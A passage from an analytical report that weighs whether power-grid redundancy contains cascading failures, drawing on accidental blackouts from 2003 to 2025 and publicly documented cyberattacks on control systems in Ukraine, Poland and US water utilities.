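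Protective equipment also made the cascade worse, as it had in Ohio, because each plant that disconnected to protect itself raised the voltage for the others. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts for short periods, and some generators had to stay connected only up to that level. Others disconnected earlier because their owners had set the protection below the required threshold, and some disconnected without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

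According to a section of the panel's report, reproduced on the blog Licencia Creative Commons (2026), the voltage in Spain was above 110 percent of normal for 16 seconds. Europe's scale for rating grid incidents counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, so this did not qualify.

At 12:33:21, protective equipment disconnected the alternating-current lines to France. A small area of southern France lost power briefly, but the rest of Europe had no disturbance. The separation therefore contained the failure, though it still affected two countries.

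The same kinds of protection have worked better against the problems they were designed for. In August 2019, a frequency disturbance in Britain cut off more than a million customers for nearly an hour, but the grid kept running. In July 2021, Spain and Portugal were separated from the rest of the European grid. According to ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, some customers lost power, but the incident rated one level below a blackout.

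The restart in 2025 depended on help from outside the affected areas. Black starts failed in at least six parts of Spain, including Galicia and much of the south, so crews had to bring in power from neighbouring zones. The connections to France and Morocco also helped. Portugal's grid was fully back at 00:22 and Spain's high-voltage network at about 04:00. Red Eléctrica said it had restored 99.95 percent of demand by 07:00.

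The blackout also disrupted railways, traffic signals and telecommunications. Telephone failures at power stations and local distributors then slowed the restart, but the main grid operators' voice systems kept working. Korkali and colleagues' simulations had suggested that it matters whether communications fail with the grid or have reliable backup power.

### Texas, 2021: load shedding that held the grid and cut the gas

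In February 2021, load shedding in Texas prevented a complete grid collapse but worsened one of the causes of the emergency. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), an inquiry by NERC and the federal energy regulator, FERC, reports that extreme cold between 8 and 20 February caused 1,045 generating units in Texas and the south-central United States to shut down, run below capacity or fail to start. For more than two days, the Texas grid was missing an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation, nearly half of its record winter demand.

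The cold also reduced gas production, starting at the wells, and many Texas power stations run on gas. Gas facilities need electricity, and when grid operators began disconnecting customers, they cut power to some of the facilities that supplied fuel to power stations. This further reduced the gas supply, which made the electricity shortage worse.

Operators still had to disconnect customers. Shortly after midnight on 15 February, generators were dropping out and frequency was falling. The disconnections the operators ordered halted the decline, and frequency had recovered by about 2 a.m. FERC and NERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) describes the disconnections across the region as necessary "to avoid entire system blackouts". These disconnections reached 23,418 megawatts, the largest controlled load shedding in US history. Unlike FirstEnergy's staff, these operators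 knew what was happening, and the trouble developed slowly enough for them to respond.

More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days in freezing weather. Operators normally rotate such cuts so that no one is without power for long, but they had difficulty doing so this time. They also had to avoid circuits reserved for automatic load shedding in case frequency fell again. At least 210 people died, and FERC and NERC connected most of the deaths to the outages, with causes including hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

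The Iberian blackout cut off more than ten times as many people, but for less than a day and in mild weather. The number of customers disconnected is therefore a poor guide to harm. A household without heating suffers much the same whether the grid collapsed or an operator cut its power to prevent a collapse.

### Two shared faults in July 2024

Grids can also lose customers without warning. In July 2024, a fault on a 230-kilovolt line led data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts to disconnect from the grid at the same time. The event happened in Virginia, according to Stradford (2025), an engineer at the consultancy TRC. The grid's relays had isolated the faulty line normally. According to the American Public Power Association, the data centres' own equipment disconnected them, which grid operators had not expected.

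In NERC's *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (2025), an engineer describes the data centres' protection as "3 strikes you're out". The equipment tolerates an isolated voltage disturbance but disconnects after several. This is a reasonable way to protect one building's computers, but the same disturbances reached many buildings with similar equipment, so they disconnected at the same time.

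Planners have traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of generators and much less for the sudden loss of demand. NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* explains that losing demand raises frequency, and that it also raises voltage because the lines are carrying less power. In Virginia, neither effect started a cascade.

Nine months later, Spain lost 1,655 megawatts of generation in its last two waves of disconnections before the grid began to break away from the rest of Europe. That was only slightly more than the demand lost in Virginia, and it also raised voltage. The difference in outcomes probably depended more on how much margin each grid had than on the size of the disturbance. Texas RE's *Considering Voltage-Sensitive Crypto Load Reductions* describes similar drops in demand in Texas, where cryptocurrency mines sharply cut their consumption after line faults,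 when operators had expected them to stay connected.

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the US security company CrowdStrike stopped computers around the world. CrowdStrike had sent it out "as part of regular operations", according to its *Executive Summary* (2024). The Hacker News (2024) reported that the update crashed millions of Windows devices. It also disrupted airlines, banks and healthcare, according to Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages*. The update triggered a dormant error in the software on customers' machines. SecurityWeek explained that CrowdStrike's checks had not included the test that would have caught the error.

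These computers failed at the same time because each had received the same update, not because the failure spread from one to the next. An organisation with two servers running the same security software could lose both at once, much as FirstEnergy lost its backup when the stalled alarm program moved to it.

The update didn't damage aircraft or medical equipment, but many physical services also need office computers. Even if all its aircraft work, an airline can't keep to its timetable if it can't check in passengers or assign crews. Relays and PLCs generally run their own specialised software, so an update for Windows machines could not crash them directly, but it could crash supervisory computers that run Windows.

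According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), about 99 percent of its Windows sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days after the update. That figure covers only computers, so it does not show how many flights left or how many patients received treatment in the meantime.

### Faults that nobody had tested for

| Event | What failed together | What limited the harm | Recovery |
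|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | Three main lines, because of untrimmed trees | Stronger neighbouring networks; automatic load shedding in some islands | Up to four days in parts of the US; over a week of rolling blackouts in parts of Ontario |
| Texas, 2021 | Power stations and gas supply, because of cold | Load shedding by operators | Up to four days |
| Virginia, July 2024 | Data centres, because of similar protection | Enough margin in the surrounding grid | No blackout |
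| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Windows computers, because of one update | Other software kept running | About 99 percent of sensors online in ten days |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Generators, because of high voltage | Separation from France | 12 hours in Portugal, 16 in Spain |

Most of these failures involved faults that did no visible harm on ordinary days. The wrong overvoltage settings at a Spanish solar plant made no difference until the voltage approached them. The error in CrowdStrike's software was already there when the update arrived. Faults in backup and protective equipment are especially likely to go unnoticed, because operators seldom need the equipment and so rarely see it fail. The Iberian panel recommended realistic black-start tests every three years and a routine check after any unexpected generator disconnection, even one that causes no trouble.

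Some of the weaknesses were well known before the failures. In February 2021, cold weather endangered the grid in that part of the United States for the fourth time in ten years. UKERC notes that the Spanish operator had already identified the lack of voltage control at renewable plants and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules.

Poor information made several of the failures worse. FirstEnergy's operators lacked alarms, and Spanish operators could neither monitor nor control most of the small rooftop solar systems that were disconnecting as voltage rose. In Virginia, operators had no reason to expect that so many customers would disconnect at once. Texas operators, by contrast, could see the shortage and had time to disconnect customers, which caused a severe partial outage but prevented a total collapse.

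These events are evidence against the strongest form of the redundancy claim, even though no attacker caused them. If contact with three trees can overwhelm a grid's safeguards when the alarms are down, a deliberate disturbance could do so too. The events are much weaker evidence against the more modest claim that safeguards confine nearly all disturbances, because official inquiries concentrate on the failures that spread. Most other failures in the line-outage records stopped almost at once.

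More encouragingly, power mostly returned within hours or a few days, because relays had disconnected lines and generators before they were seriously damaged.

### An opponent who adapts

Nobody interfered with the crews who restored power after the 2003 and 2025 blackouts. An intruder who still had access might interfere, so the restoration times from those blackouts are probably too optimistic for an attack that does the same initial damage. They would also be too optimistic if the attack had stopped relays from protecting the equipment.

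FirstEnergy's operators could have recovered some awareness because the underlying data was still accurate and their neighbours had good readings. Accidents usually hide or delay information, but an adversary could also falsify it, and the 2003 investigation contains little evidence about how well operators would cope with false but plausible readings. Phone calls from neighbouring utilities would presumably still help if the operators believed them.

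Accidents are also a poor guide to how difficult an attack would be. The Iberian blackout required high voltage, slow manual controls, badly set protection and a lightly loaded grid, all on the same afternoon. Red Eléctrica described this combination as going beyond the N-1 criterion. An attacker might not have to wait for such conditions to coincide by chance, but would have to recognise weaknesses that many of the grid's own engineers had missed, and then influence enough of them to cause a blackout. The investigations show that dangerous combinations exist, but they can't be used to estimate how often someone would find and exploit one.

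Engineers can correct the faults that an accident reveals, and storms do not adapt to the repairs. After the 2003 blackout, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force recommended mandatory reliability rules with substantial penalties, and North America now has binding standards. A long run without another blackout on that scale would be good evidence that such measures work against trees, weather and worn equipment, but weaker evidence that they work against an attacker who studies the rules for gaps.

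It may also be hard to tell an attack from an accident afterwards. The Iberian panel had a legal mandate and nearly a year to work, but it could not establish why some generators had disconnected, because fault records were missing, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*. Investigators have clearer evidence of deliberate interference in a few other cases, including the outages that intruders caused in Ukraine.

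## Intrusions into industrial control systems on the public record

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. It was the first publicly acknowledged cyberattack to cause a power outage, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information. Over the next ten years, attackers blacked out parts of Ukraine twice more, tampered with a safety system in Saudi Arabia, cut the heating to apartment blocks in Lviv and wrecked equipment at some 30 Polish wind and solar farms. None of these attacks set off a wide cascade. That could mean the safeguards work, or that nobody capable of causing a cascade has seriously tried.

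### Ukraine, 2015 to 2022

Dragos, a US company that specialises in control system security, reports in *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack* that the intruders spent six months learning how the operators worked before the 2015 attack. They then opened breakers at more than 50 substations, according to CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), a case study by a US programme on attacks against operational technology. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, adds that the attacks on the three companies began within 30 minutes of one another and that several people outside the companies operated the breakers. Malware helped to prepare the attack and delay the repairs.

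The intruders also tried to slow the recovery. They wiped computers and permanently disabled communications equipment at substations. At one company, thousands of bogus phone calls kept customers from reporting outages. Staff switched to manual operation and restored power within several hours, but two months later all three companies were still operating under constraints.

As far as the published accounts show, customers lost power because an intruder opened a breaker between them and the grid, not because one failure led to another. These were simultaneous local outages on a large scale. SANS and E-ISAC rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, but noted that the companies would probably rate it high or critical. Disconnecting local customers also reduces the load on the main transmission lines, so the attack did little to test the protection that stops overloads from spreading.

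A year later the attackers moved on to the transmission grid, where an overload can spread much further. On 17 December 2016, they disconnected about 200 megawatts at one substation in the Kyiv region for an hour, according to OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university lecture notes. That was around a fifth of the city's consumption. This time, malware carried out the disconnection semi-autonomously. *Anatomy of an attack* (2019), a conference paper on the malware, describes the direct effects as "rather unimpressive" given what the malware could have done.

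Dragos later re-examined the 2016 attack and concluded that the outage was meant only as a first step. The attackers also tried and failed to disable protective relays. SecurityWeek reports that Joe Slowik, the Dragos researcher behind the reassessment, believes they wanted wider outages and physical destruction.

The third outage came during the full-scale war. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology*, by Proska, Wolfram and colleagues at the Google-owned security company Mandiant (2023), describes how intruders caused an unplanned outage that coincided with Russian missile strikes. The report does not name the victim. The intruders had access to the victim's systems by June 2022 and cut the power on 10 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian APT Sandworm Disrupted Power in Ukraine Using Novel OT Techniques*. Two days later they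 wiped data, apparently to hinder the investigation. The outage affected one substation and lasted less than a day, SC Media reports.

Researchers attribute all three outages to Sandworm, a group they link to Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU. In April 2022, Ukrainian responders stopped Sandworm from using a new version of the 2016 malware against an energy company, according to the security company ESET.

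### Saudi Arabia, Lviv and the United States

In 2017, intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant used malware now known as Triton to tamper with the plant's safety system. The system detected an internal error and shut the plant down, and the investigation that followed uncovered the intrusion. Staff had attributed an earlier shutdown that summer to an equipment fault. Nobody was hurt, but the case worried engineers because the intruders had targeted the last automatic barrier between a bad command and an explosion or a release of toxic gas.

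NotPetya, which Sandworm released in June 2017, spread through a Ukrainian accounting program and destroyed data at companies around the world, though it was not aimed at control systems. The shipping line Maersk had to rebuild most of its computers. The harm reached far beyond Ukraine because so many companies had the same software and connected networks. The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 was similar in that respect, but NotPetya also copied itself from one computer to the next.

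The best-known disruption in the United States began in May 2021, when criminals seeking a ransom encrypted business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the East Coast's fuel. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution and kept it shut for about five days. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and filling stations across the south-east ran dry. No one found evidence that the criminals had reached the pipeline's controls. The harm spread widely through a management decision and panic buying, which models of electrical failure don't include.

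In January 2024, a cyberattack on a municipal heating company in Lviv, in western Ukraine, left more than 600 apartment buildings without heat for about two days in freezing weather. Heating networks serve a single town or district, so a failure in one does not spread to others, but the residents had no other large system to draw heat from.

A month later, US agencies reported that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications organisations. It had kept access to some of these networks for at least five years. The agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war, because its choice of victims made little sense for spying. China denied involvement. The agencies reported no disruption.

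### Poland, December 2025

In the most fully documented recent case, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants and a manufacturing company in Poland on 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's national computer emergency team, likens the attacks to arson because their only purpose was to destroy. *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* by Dragos, which took part in the response, calls the incident the first major coordinated attack on small, scattered power sources.

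At the wind and solar farms, the attackers wrecked equipment that linked each site to the local grid operator. The operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating. Korkali and colleagues' linked networks had held up better under this condition, in which losing communications does not stop generation.

CERT Polska judged that the attackers' access was deep enough to threaten generation at the farms, but that losing all 30 would not have endangered the stability of the Polish grid in that period. The affected sites had a capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts, or 5 percent of the country's output, according to ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites*. The grid in Spain and Portugal collapsed after losing about twice that amount of generation, when operators were already struggling to control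 its voltage. CERT Polska's finding about stability therefore depends on how much margin the Polish grid had in late December, and it might not hold when the margin is smaller.

In two cases, the attackers also disabled protective relays. This had no consequences, but those sites would have had less protection if an electrical fault had followed.

Similarities among the farms helped the attackers. Many farms used the same makes of equipment, often still on factory settings, which the attackers could damage with partly automated tools. Dragos points out that such farms are built to tight budgets and many are too small to fall under the security rules for larger plants. But the automation was crude. When it failed on one device, it did not continue to the others in that part of the network. Some control computers survived because someone had changed the default password.

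The larger of the two heat and power plants supplies almost half a million customers. Intruders were active in its network between March and July 2025 and again towards the end of the year, although CERT Polska could not fully confirm that it was the same group both times. On 29 December they tried to run a wiper, a program that destroys data, but the plant's security software blocked it and the heat supply continued throughout. ESET, whose software protected a Polish energy company against the same wiper, found three versions of it. After the first failed, the attackers changed the code and tried again twice in one day.

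Officials disagreed about how close Poland had come to a blackout. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the system was never at risk, according to Dragos. Another senior minister said the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout, and the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* claims that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. But CERT Polska's figure of nearly half a million refers to heating customers, and it found no threat to the stability of the grid. The danger to heating is also uncertain, because ESET found nothing in the wiper that targeted control equipment, although the attackers may have had other tools for that.

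CERT Polska also concluded that a language model had probably written most of another destructive script from the campaign. If so, AI played a small part in the Polish attacks, but there is no sign that it chose the targets or directed the work.

The attack on the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, became public only in August 2026. It disrupted the physical process more than any of the other attacks. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attackers stopped a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water, and locked the operators out of the controllers. The operators reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups. The outage was short, and no customers lost heat or electricity.

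The attackers were active in the plant's network for nearly five hours that day. The operators began restoring it after about two hours, a rare example of recovery with an intruder still present. The recovery succeeded, but it involved only one plant, and the staff had working backups at hand. A transmission operator would have to do the same across many sites at once.

The intruder had reached this plant through one of the wind farms. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* notes that the two had no direct relationship beyond a shared communications network. No electrical failure passed between them. An assessment of power flows alone would have treated the two sites as separate and missed the intruder's route.

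### Which Russian agency

The first companies to name a culprit blamed Sandworm. Dragos attributed the attacks with moderate confidence to a group it calls Electrum, which overlaps with Sandworm. ESET attributed them to Sandworm with medium confidence because the wiper and how it was distributed resembled the group's earlier work. ESET noted as counterevidence that Sandworm had usually operated covertly in Poland, spying or disguising its attacks as ransomware.

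CERT Polska found that the computers and routers used in the attack largely matched those of a group other than Sandworm, known as Static Tundra, Berserk Bear or Dragonfly, among other names. It found the similarities to Sandworm's malware too general to support an attribution and could not determine whether Sandworm had taken part.

In July 2026, governments backed CERT Polska's attribution. The European Union's *Cyber / Russia* statement blames the 16th Centre of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) for sabotage of Polish heat and power plants, and Britain named the same unit. Poland's foreign ministry welcomed the decision in the Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026). The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* notes that Russia has repeatedly denied carrying out such operations. In June, ESET's published position was still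 that Sandworm was responsible, according to the Polish trade article *Coraz więcej rosyjskich i chińskich cyberataków na Polskę*.

Both attributions could be partly right. ESET attributes only the data-wiping to Sandworm and allows that another group may have carried out the earlier stages, as ESET saw in Ukraine in 2025. On the published evidence, the case for the FSB looks stronger because it is based on the infrastructure used in several stages of the attack, while the case for Sandworm depends mostly on similar tools and methods, which others could copy.

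Who carried out the attack affects what it shows about attackers' restraint. Sandworm has carried out destructive attacks for a decade. The group that CERT Polska identified was known for its interest in energy companies and its ability to attack industrial devices, but no one had publicly linked it to a destructive attack before. If it was responsible, a group that had long limited itself to gaining access to systems has begun using that access to cause damage.

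### The cases side by side

| Case | Time inside beforehand | Sites hit | People affected | Duration | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | About six months | More than 50 substations | About 225,000 customers | Several hours | Manual operation |
| Ukraine, 2016 | No clear figure | One substation | Users of about a fifth of Kyiv's power | One hour | Quick restoration; failed attempt on relays |
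| Saudi Arabia (Triton), 2017 | At least two months | One plant | None outside the plant | No clear figure | The safety system shut the plant down |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | About a week | One company's business computers | Drivers in the south-eastern US | About five days | The pipeline was undamaged |
| Ukraine, 2022 | About four months | One substation | No clear figure | Less than a day | No clear account |
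| Lviv, 2024 | Several months | One heating company | More than 600 apartment buildings | About two days | The heating network was local |
| Volt Typhoon, made public 2023–24 | Five years or more in some cases | Many US organisations | None | No disruption | The intruders did not act |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Three weeks or more at some sites | More than 30 | None | No loss of supply | Farms could run without remote control |
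| Large Polish heat plant, 2025 | Up to nine months | One | None | No loss of supply | Security software |
| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | 11 days | One | None | Short outage inside the plant | Operators with backups |

NotPetya is not in the table because it hit thousands of office networks and has no single set of figures. The longest power outage in the table lasted less than a day, but several of the accidents in North America and Texas lasted for days and affected millions of people.

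### The case that containment works

Safeguards that engineers had built for this purpose limited the harm from several of these attacks. The Saudi plant shut itself down safely. Polish wind farms ran without outside instructions, and the staff of the smaller heat plant had kept copies of the programs they needed. In 2015, Ukrainian crews could still operate equipment by hand after the intruders ruined part of the remote control system. These cases illustrate the redundancy claim's third premise, that people can take over when the computers fail.

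The 2015 attack is the most demanding test of that premise, because it took out dozens of substations and the attackers had planned to obstruct the repairs. Restoring supply still took only hours. Utilities with fewer field staff, or whose staff have never had to run the system by hand, might take longer. SANS and E-ISAC note that extensive automation made the three companies attractive targets, but the companies could evidently still run the system by hand.

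Most of this evidence is about recovery, or about harm that a safeguard prevented at one site. Much less of it is about whether the grid's defences would stop a failure from spreading. None of the published accounts describes an attack that forced a transmission grid to shed load or break into islands to survive. The attackers disconnected local customers in 2015 and 200 megawatts in 2016, and the only generation they stopped in Poland was a steam turbine at the smaller heat plant. A grid that meets the N-1 criterion should absorb disturbances of this size, so even someone who doubted the redundancy claim would have expected no cascade.

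There are also too few cases to support much confidence. Only four of the attacks interrupted electricity supply or generation: the three in Ukraine and the one on the smaller Polish heat plant. If each had a one-in-four chance of starting a wide cascade, there would still be nearly a one-in-three chance that none of them did (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). The record makes a very high chance per attack unlikely, but four cases are too few to distinguish a chance of one in four from one in a thousand. The same group also carried out all three Ukrainian attacks, so they are more like repeated attempts by one attacker than a sample of what attackers in general can do.

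### The case that attackers fell short

Some attackers clearly did not want to cause a cascade. The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline wanted money, and the fuel shutdown brought them unwanted police attention. The 2022 outage in Ukraine came while Russia was already destroying power stations there with missiles, so a cyberattack could add little damage. Mandiant's chief analyst, John Hultquist, quoted in SC Media, thought the attack's purpose was psychological. These cases provide almost no evidence about whether containment would have held against someone who wanted to defeat it.

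Volt Typhoon is the clearest example of a group holding back. If the US agencies are right about its purpose, it spent years preparing to cause disruption and chose not to. It probably held back more from fear of retaliation than from doubt that an attack would work, and a war could remove that fear. But the agencies found the group mainly in office networks, and that access does not show that it could have operated the equipment.

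The limited effect of the 2016 attack on Kyiv is harder to explain by the attackers' restraint. If Dragos is right, they wanted to do lasting damage but caused only an hour's outage. Dragos writes that the attack on the relays "as implemented failed", which suggests a mistake by the attackers as much as a successful defence. Had it worked, the damage would have depended on the substation's other safeguards and the operators' response, and nobody can tell from the record how severe it would have been.

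Restraint also doesn't explain the Polish attack well. The attackers set out to destroy equipment in midwinter, and they stopped a turbine at the smaller heat plant on the same morning that they left the wind farms generating. They more likely did not know how to do more at the farms, or had not prepared for it. Dragos similarly thinks that attackers with deeper knowledge of the individual sites, or the same access at more of them, might have been able to disrupt operations. CERT Polska thinks incomplete reconnaissance is the most likely reason the attackers failed to connect to some of the equipment at the smaller heat plant.

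A shortage of knowledge and preparation explains more of these cases than restraint does. Breaking in was seldom the hardest part. SANS and E-ISAC considered the 2015 attackers' greatest strength to be their ability to study the three companies for months and then carry out a synchronised attack, rather than their tools or expertise. The attackers used several people on the day and caused an outage of a few hours. Attackers most often managed to wipe computers, which requires much less knowledge of the industrial process but usually left the electricity or heat running.

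The variety of sites slowed attackers down, as the fourth premise holds, because they had to learn how each one worked. This supports the redundancy claim, but attackers could overcome that obstacle with more people, more time or better tools, even if nothing about the grid changed. The Polish farms also weaken the claim by showing how little variety there may be among new, small installations. The attackers were able to repeat the same damage at more than 30 of them, but apparently lacked a way to turn it into a loss of power.

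The two explanations can both be true of one attack. At the large Polish heat plant, security software stopped the wiper, so containment worked. The wiper might also have been the wrong tool, and failed to stop the heat even if it had run. Investigators can establish from the plant's records that the software stopped the wiper, but whether the heat would have stayed on otherwise depends on what the attackers would have done next.

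### What the public record leaves out

Maintenance was under way on 29 December at the plant that lost its turbine, so the staff blamed a contractor's engineers and notified the authorities only for information. CERT Polska opened an investigation because it already knew about the other attacks that day. Without them, the event would probably have been recorded as a maintenance mistake. The analysis took more than three months, and investigators could reconstruct the intruder's path only because one router ran older software that had kept its logs through a reset. The operators had unavoidably erased some evidence when they reset the controllers to get the plant running.

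The Saudi plant's first shutdown had similarly been mistaken for an equipment fault. Companies must therefore have recorded some attacks as accidents, and it is impossible to say how many. The Record contrasts CERT Polska's advice to report unexplained failures with the more limited duties under NIS2, the European Union's cybersecurity law. Companies have little reason to look for an attack they don't suspect, and fear for their reputation may discourage them from reporting one they do.

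Attackers make this worse by destroying evidence. They wiped systems in Ukraine in 2015 and 2022, and they reset or damaged the devices they had used in Poland. The US team that went to Ukraine after the 2015 attack relied on interviews with staff at six organisations and could not independently review the technical evidence. At three of the six, the intrusions didn't affect operations and might never have been noticed if the other three organisations hadn't lost power.

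Even cases that investigators recognise can take a long time to reach the public. Mandiant published its account of the October 2022 outage 13 months later and did not name the victim. Tusk spoke of attacks on two heat and power plants in January 2026, according to ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*, but a technical account of the smaller one did not appear until August. ESET says it investigated more than ten destructive malware incidents in 2025 that it attributes to Sandworm, nearly all in Ukraine, and only a few of these are widely known.

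The sources have their own interests. Dragos and ESET sell protection against attacks like these, and ESET's account of the blocked wiper makes its product look good. Governments may want to deter an enemy, reassure voters or justify sanctions, which could explain why Polish and British officials described the same attack so differently. Ukraine also makes up a large part of the record. It has been at war with a capable attacker, and CISA credits its government with working openly with foreign investigators. When a country reports few attacks, outsiders can't tell whether it suffers fewer or discloses less.

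A cascade that blacked out millions of people would be impossible to hide, so it is fairly safe to say that no publicly known intrusion has caused one. Quiet intrusions and small disruptions are much easier to miss. If the record omits many of them, the share of intrusions that lead to a cascade is even lower than it appears, which supports the redundancy claim. But in most of the missing cases the intruder probably never tried to cause an outage, so counting them would provide little evidence of how the grid would cope with an intruder who did.

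The cause of a blackout is also easier to hide than the blackout itself. Large failures get long investigations, and the inquiries into the Ohio and Iberian blackouts found ordinary causes for most of what happened. Smaller outages rarely get that much attention, so one on the scale of the one-hour outage in Kyiv could be mistaken for a fault if the intruder left few traces and no one expected an attack.

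## The attacks on utilities in 2026 and AI's recorded part in them

In July 2026, intruders targeted more than 100 American water systems. A few weeks later, US agencies reported that attackers were using AI to write attack scripts for industrial controllers. The published evidence connects the two only loosely, although some news coverage combined them into one story about AI-powered attacks on utilities. The evidence that Iran was involved in the water attacks is much stronger than the evidence that the attackers used AI.

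### Tampering with alarms and safety limits

On 7 April 2026, the FBI, CISA and five other US agencies issued a joint advisory, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), and extended it on 22 July. The United States was by then at war with Iran. According to the agencies, a group affiliated with Iran had been disrupting programmable logic controllers at local governments, water utilities and energy organisations since at least March. It altered the controllers' programs and the readings on operators' screens. In a few cases this interrupted operations and cost the victims money. The agencies describe no disruption beyond the organisations that the group attacked.

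In the July update, the agencies reported that the group had installed a program at one American site that kept the equipment's normal functions but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. The agencies also found changes that disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could become unsafe without its operators knowing.

FirstEnergy's operators lost their alarms in 2003, but their readings stayed accurate. This group interfered with both alarms and readings. Such interference could raise the propagation rate, λ, on a transmission grid, but the agencies have not reported any there.

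The agencies had seen similar attacks in late 2023, when a group called CyberAv3ngers compromised at least 75 devices in the United States. The US government ties the group to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of the country's armed forces. In those attacks, the group typically left a political slogan on the operator's screen.

### The attacks on water systems in July

On 26 and 27 July, hackers disrupted controls at water towers and treatment plants in more than 30 Minnesota communities. The University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) describes the attack as coordinated. Some utilities went offline, and the city of Braham asked residents to use as little water as possible, according to CPO Magazine's *Cyber Attack by Suspected Iranian Hackers Hits 36 Minnesota Water Utilities*.

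By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described the effects in a public notice, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The intruders had locked staff out of controllers, which left some utilities unable to monitor their equipment and others unable to run it remotely. Some utilities lost water pressure and some had flooding. When pressure drops, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, so a utility may tell customers to boil their water before anyone has found contamination.

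CISA (2026) confirmed the same day that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. Officials in Clayton County, near Atlanta, issued a brief notice after a pump station failed overnight, according to OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* (2026). Outages also occurred in New Jersey and Michigan.

Published counts of the victims measure different things. Officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the attacks had reached at least a dozen states (*Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks*, 2026). *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, from the think tank CSIS, puts the number of affected municipalities at 100. CISA reported that attackers targeted more than 100 exposed systems in July. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone,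 CISA Confirms* (2026) calls this the first figure from a federal agency. Many of those systems may have kept working normally. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, told Iowa PBS that the intruders had caused disruption in "a very small number of cases".

The country has more than 150,000 water systems, so the attacks would have stopped fewer than one in a thousand even if every targeted system had failed. George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI wrote in a summary of NBC News' reporting that there was no evidence of unsafe drinking water.

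The FBI and EPA attribute the differences in harm partly to what each controller did, since losing one that only monitored a tank mattered less than losing one that ran a pump. Harm also depended on whether staff could switch to manual operation, which CSIS thinks Minnesota and other states did extremely quickly. CSIS credits manual control and backup water with preventing severe effects such as flooding or contamination. The FBI did have reports of flooding, so this slightly overstates their success, but manual operation does seem to have kept most of the disruption short and local. A few utilities had avoided the problem. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Cedar Rapids, Iowa, which supplies about 135,000 people, was largely safe because it had never connected its water controls to the internet.

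The attacks caused simultaneous local outages. One town's failed pump station does not overload the next town's, so the attacks did not test whether protection can stop a failure from spreading. For small water utilities, however, they cast serious doubt on the assumption that sites differ too much for an attacker to hit many of them together. The FBI and EPA noticed that outside contractors had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, which may have let the intruders repeat one success at many sites. Suppliers can create another shared weakness. Hackers also breached Micro-Comm, a supplier to water utilities, which advised its customers to change their passwords. The company told The Jerusalem Post that the FBI considered the breach opportunistic (*US water sector hack raises concerns over Iran-linked cyberattacks*).

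### How firmly the evidence points to Iran

Seven US agencies formally attributed the activity described in the April advisory to a group affiliated with Iran. The government has not formally attributed the July attacks on water systems, and the FBI and EPA referred only to "malicious cyber actors". Two people familiar with the matter told The Philadelphia Inquirer that US intelligence agencies were confident the IRGC was responsible, but still disagreed in August about which part of it had carried out the attacks. One of the two people suggested that officials might be reluctant to contradict President Trump, who had said publicly that he did not think Iran was responsible.

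Other evidence also points to Iran. WIRED's *A Leaked Memo Ties Cyberattacks on Minnesota Water Utilities to Iran* (2026) describes a memo showing that Minnesota's intelligence-sharing centre found the attacks there "aligned" with the campaign in the April advisory. CyberAv3ngers claimed responsibility, although CSIS warns that Iranian groups often exaggerate what they have done.

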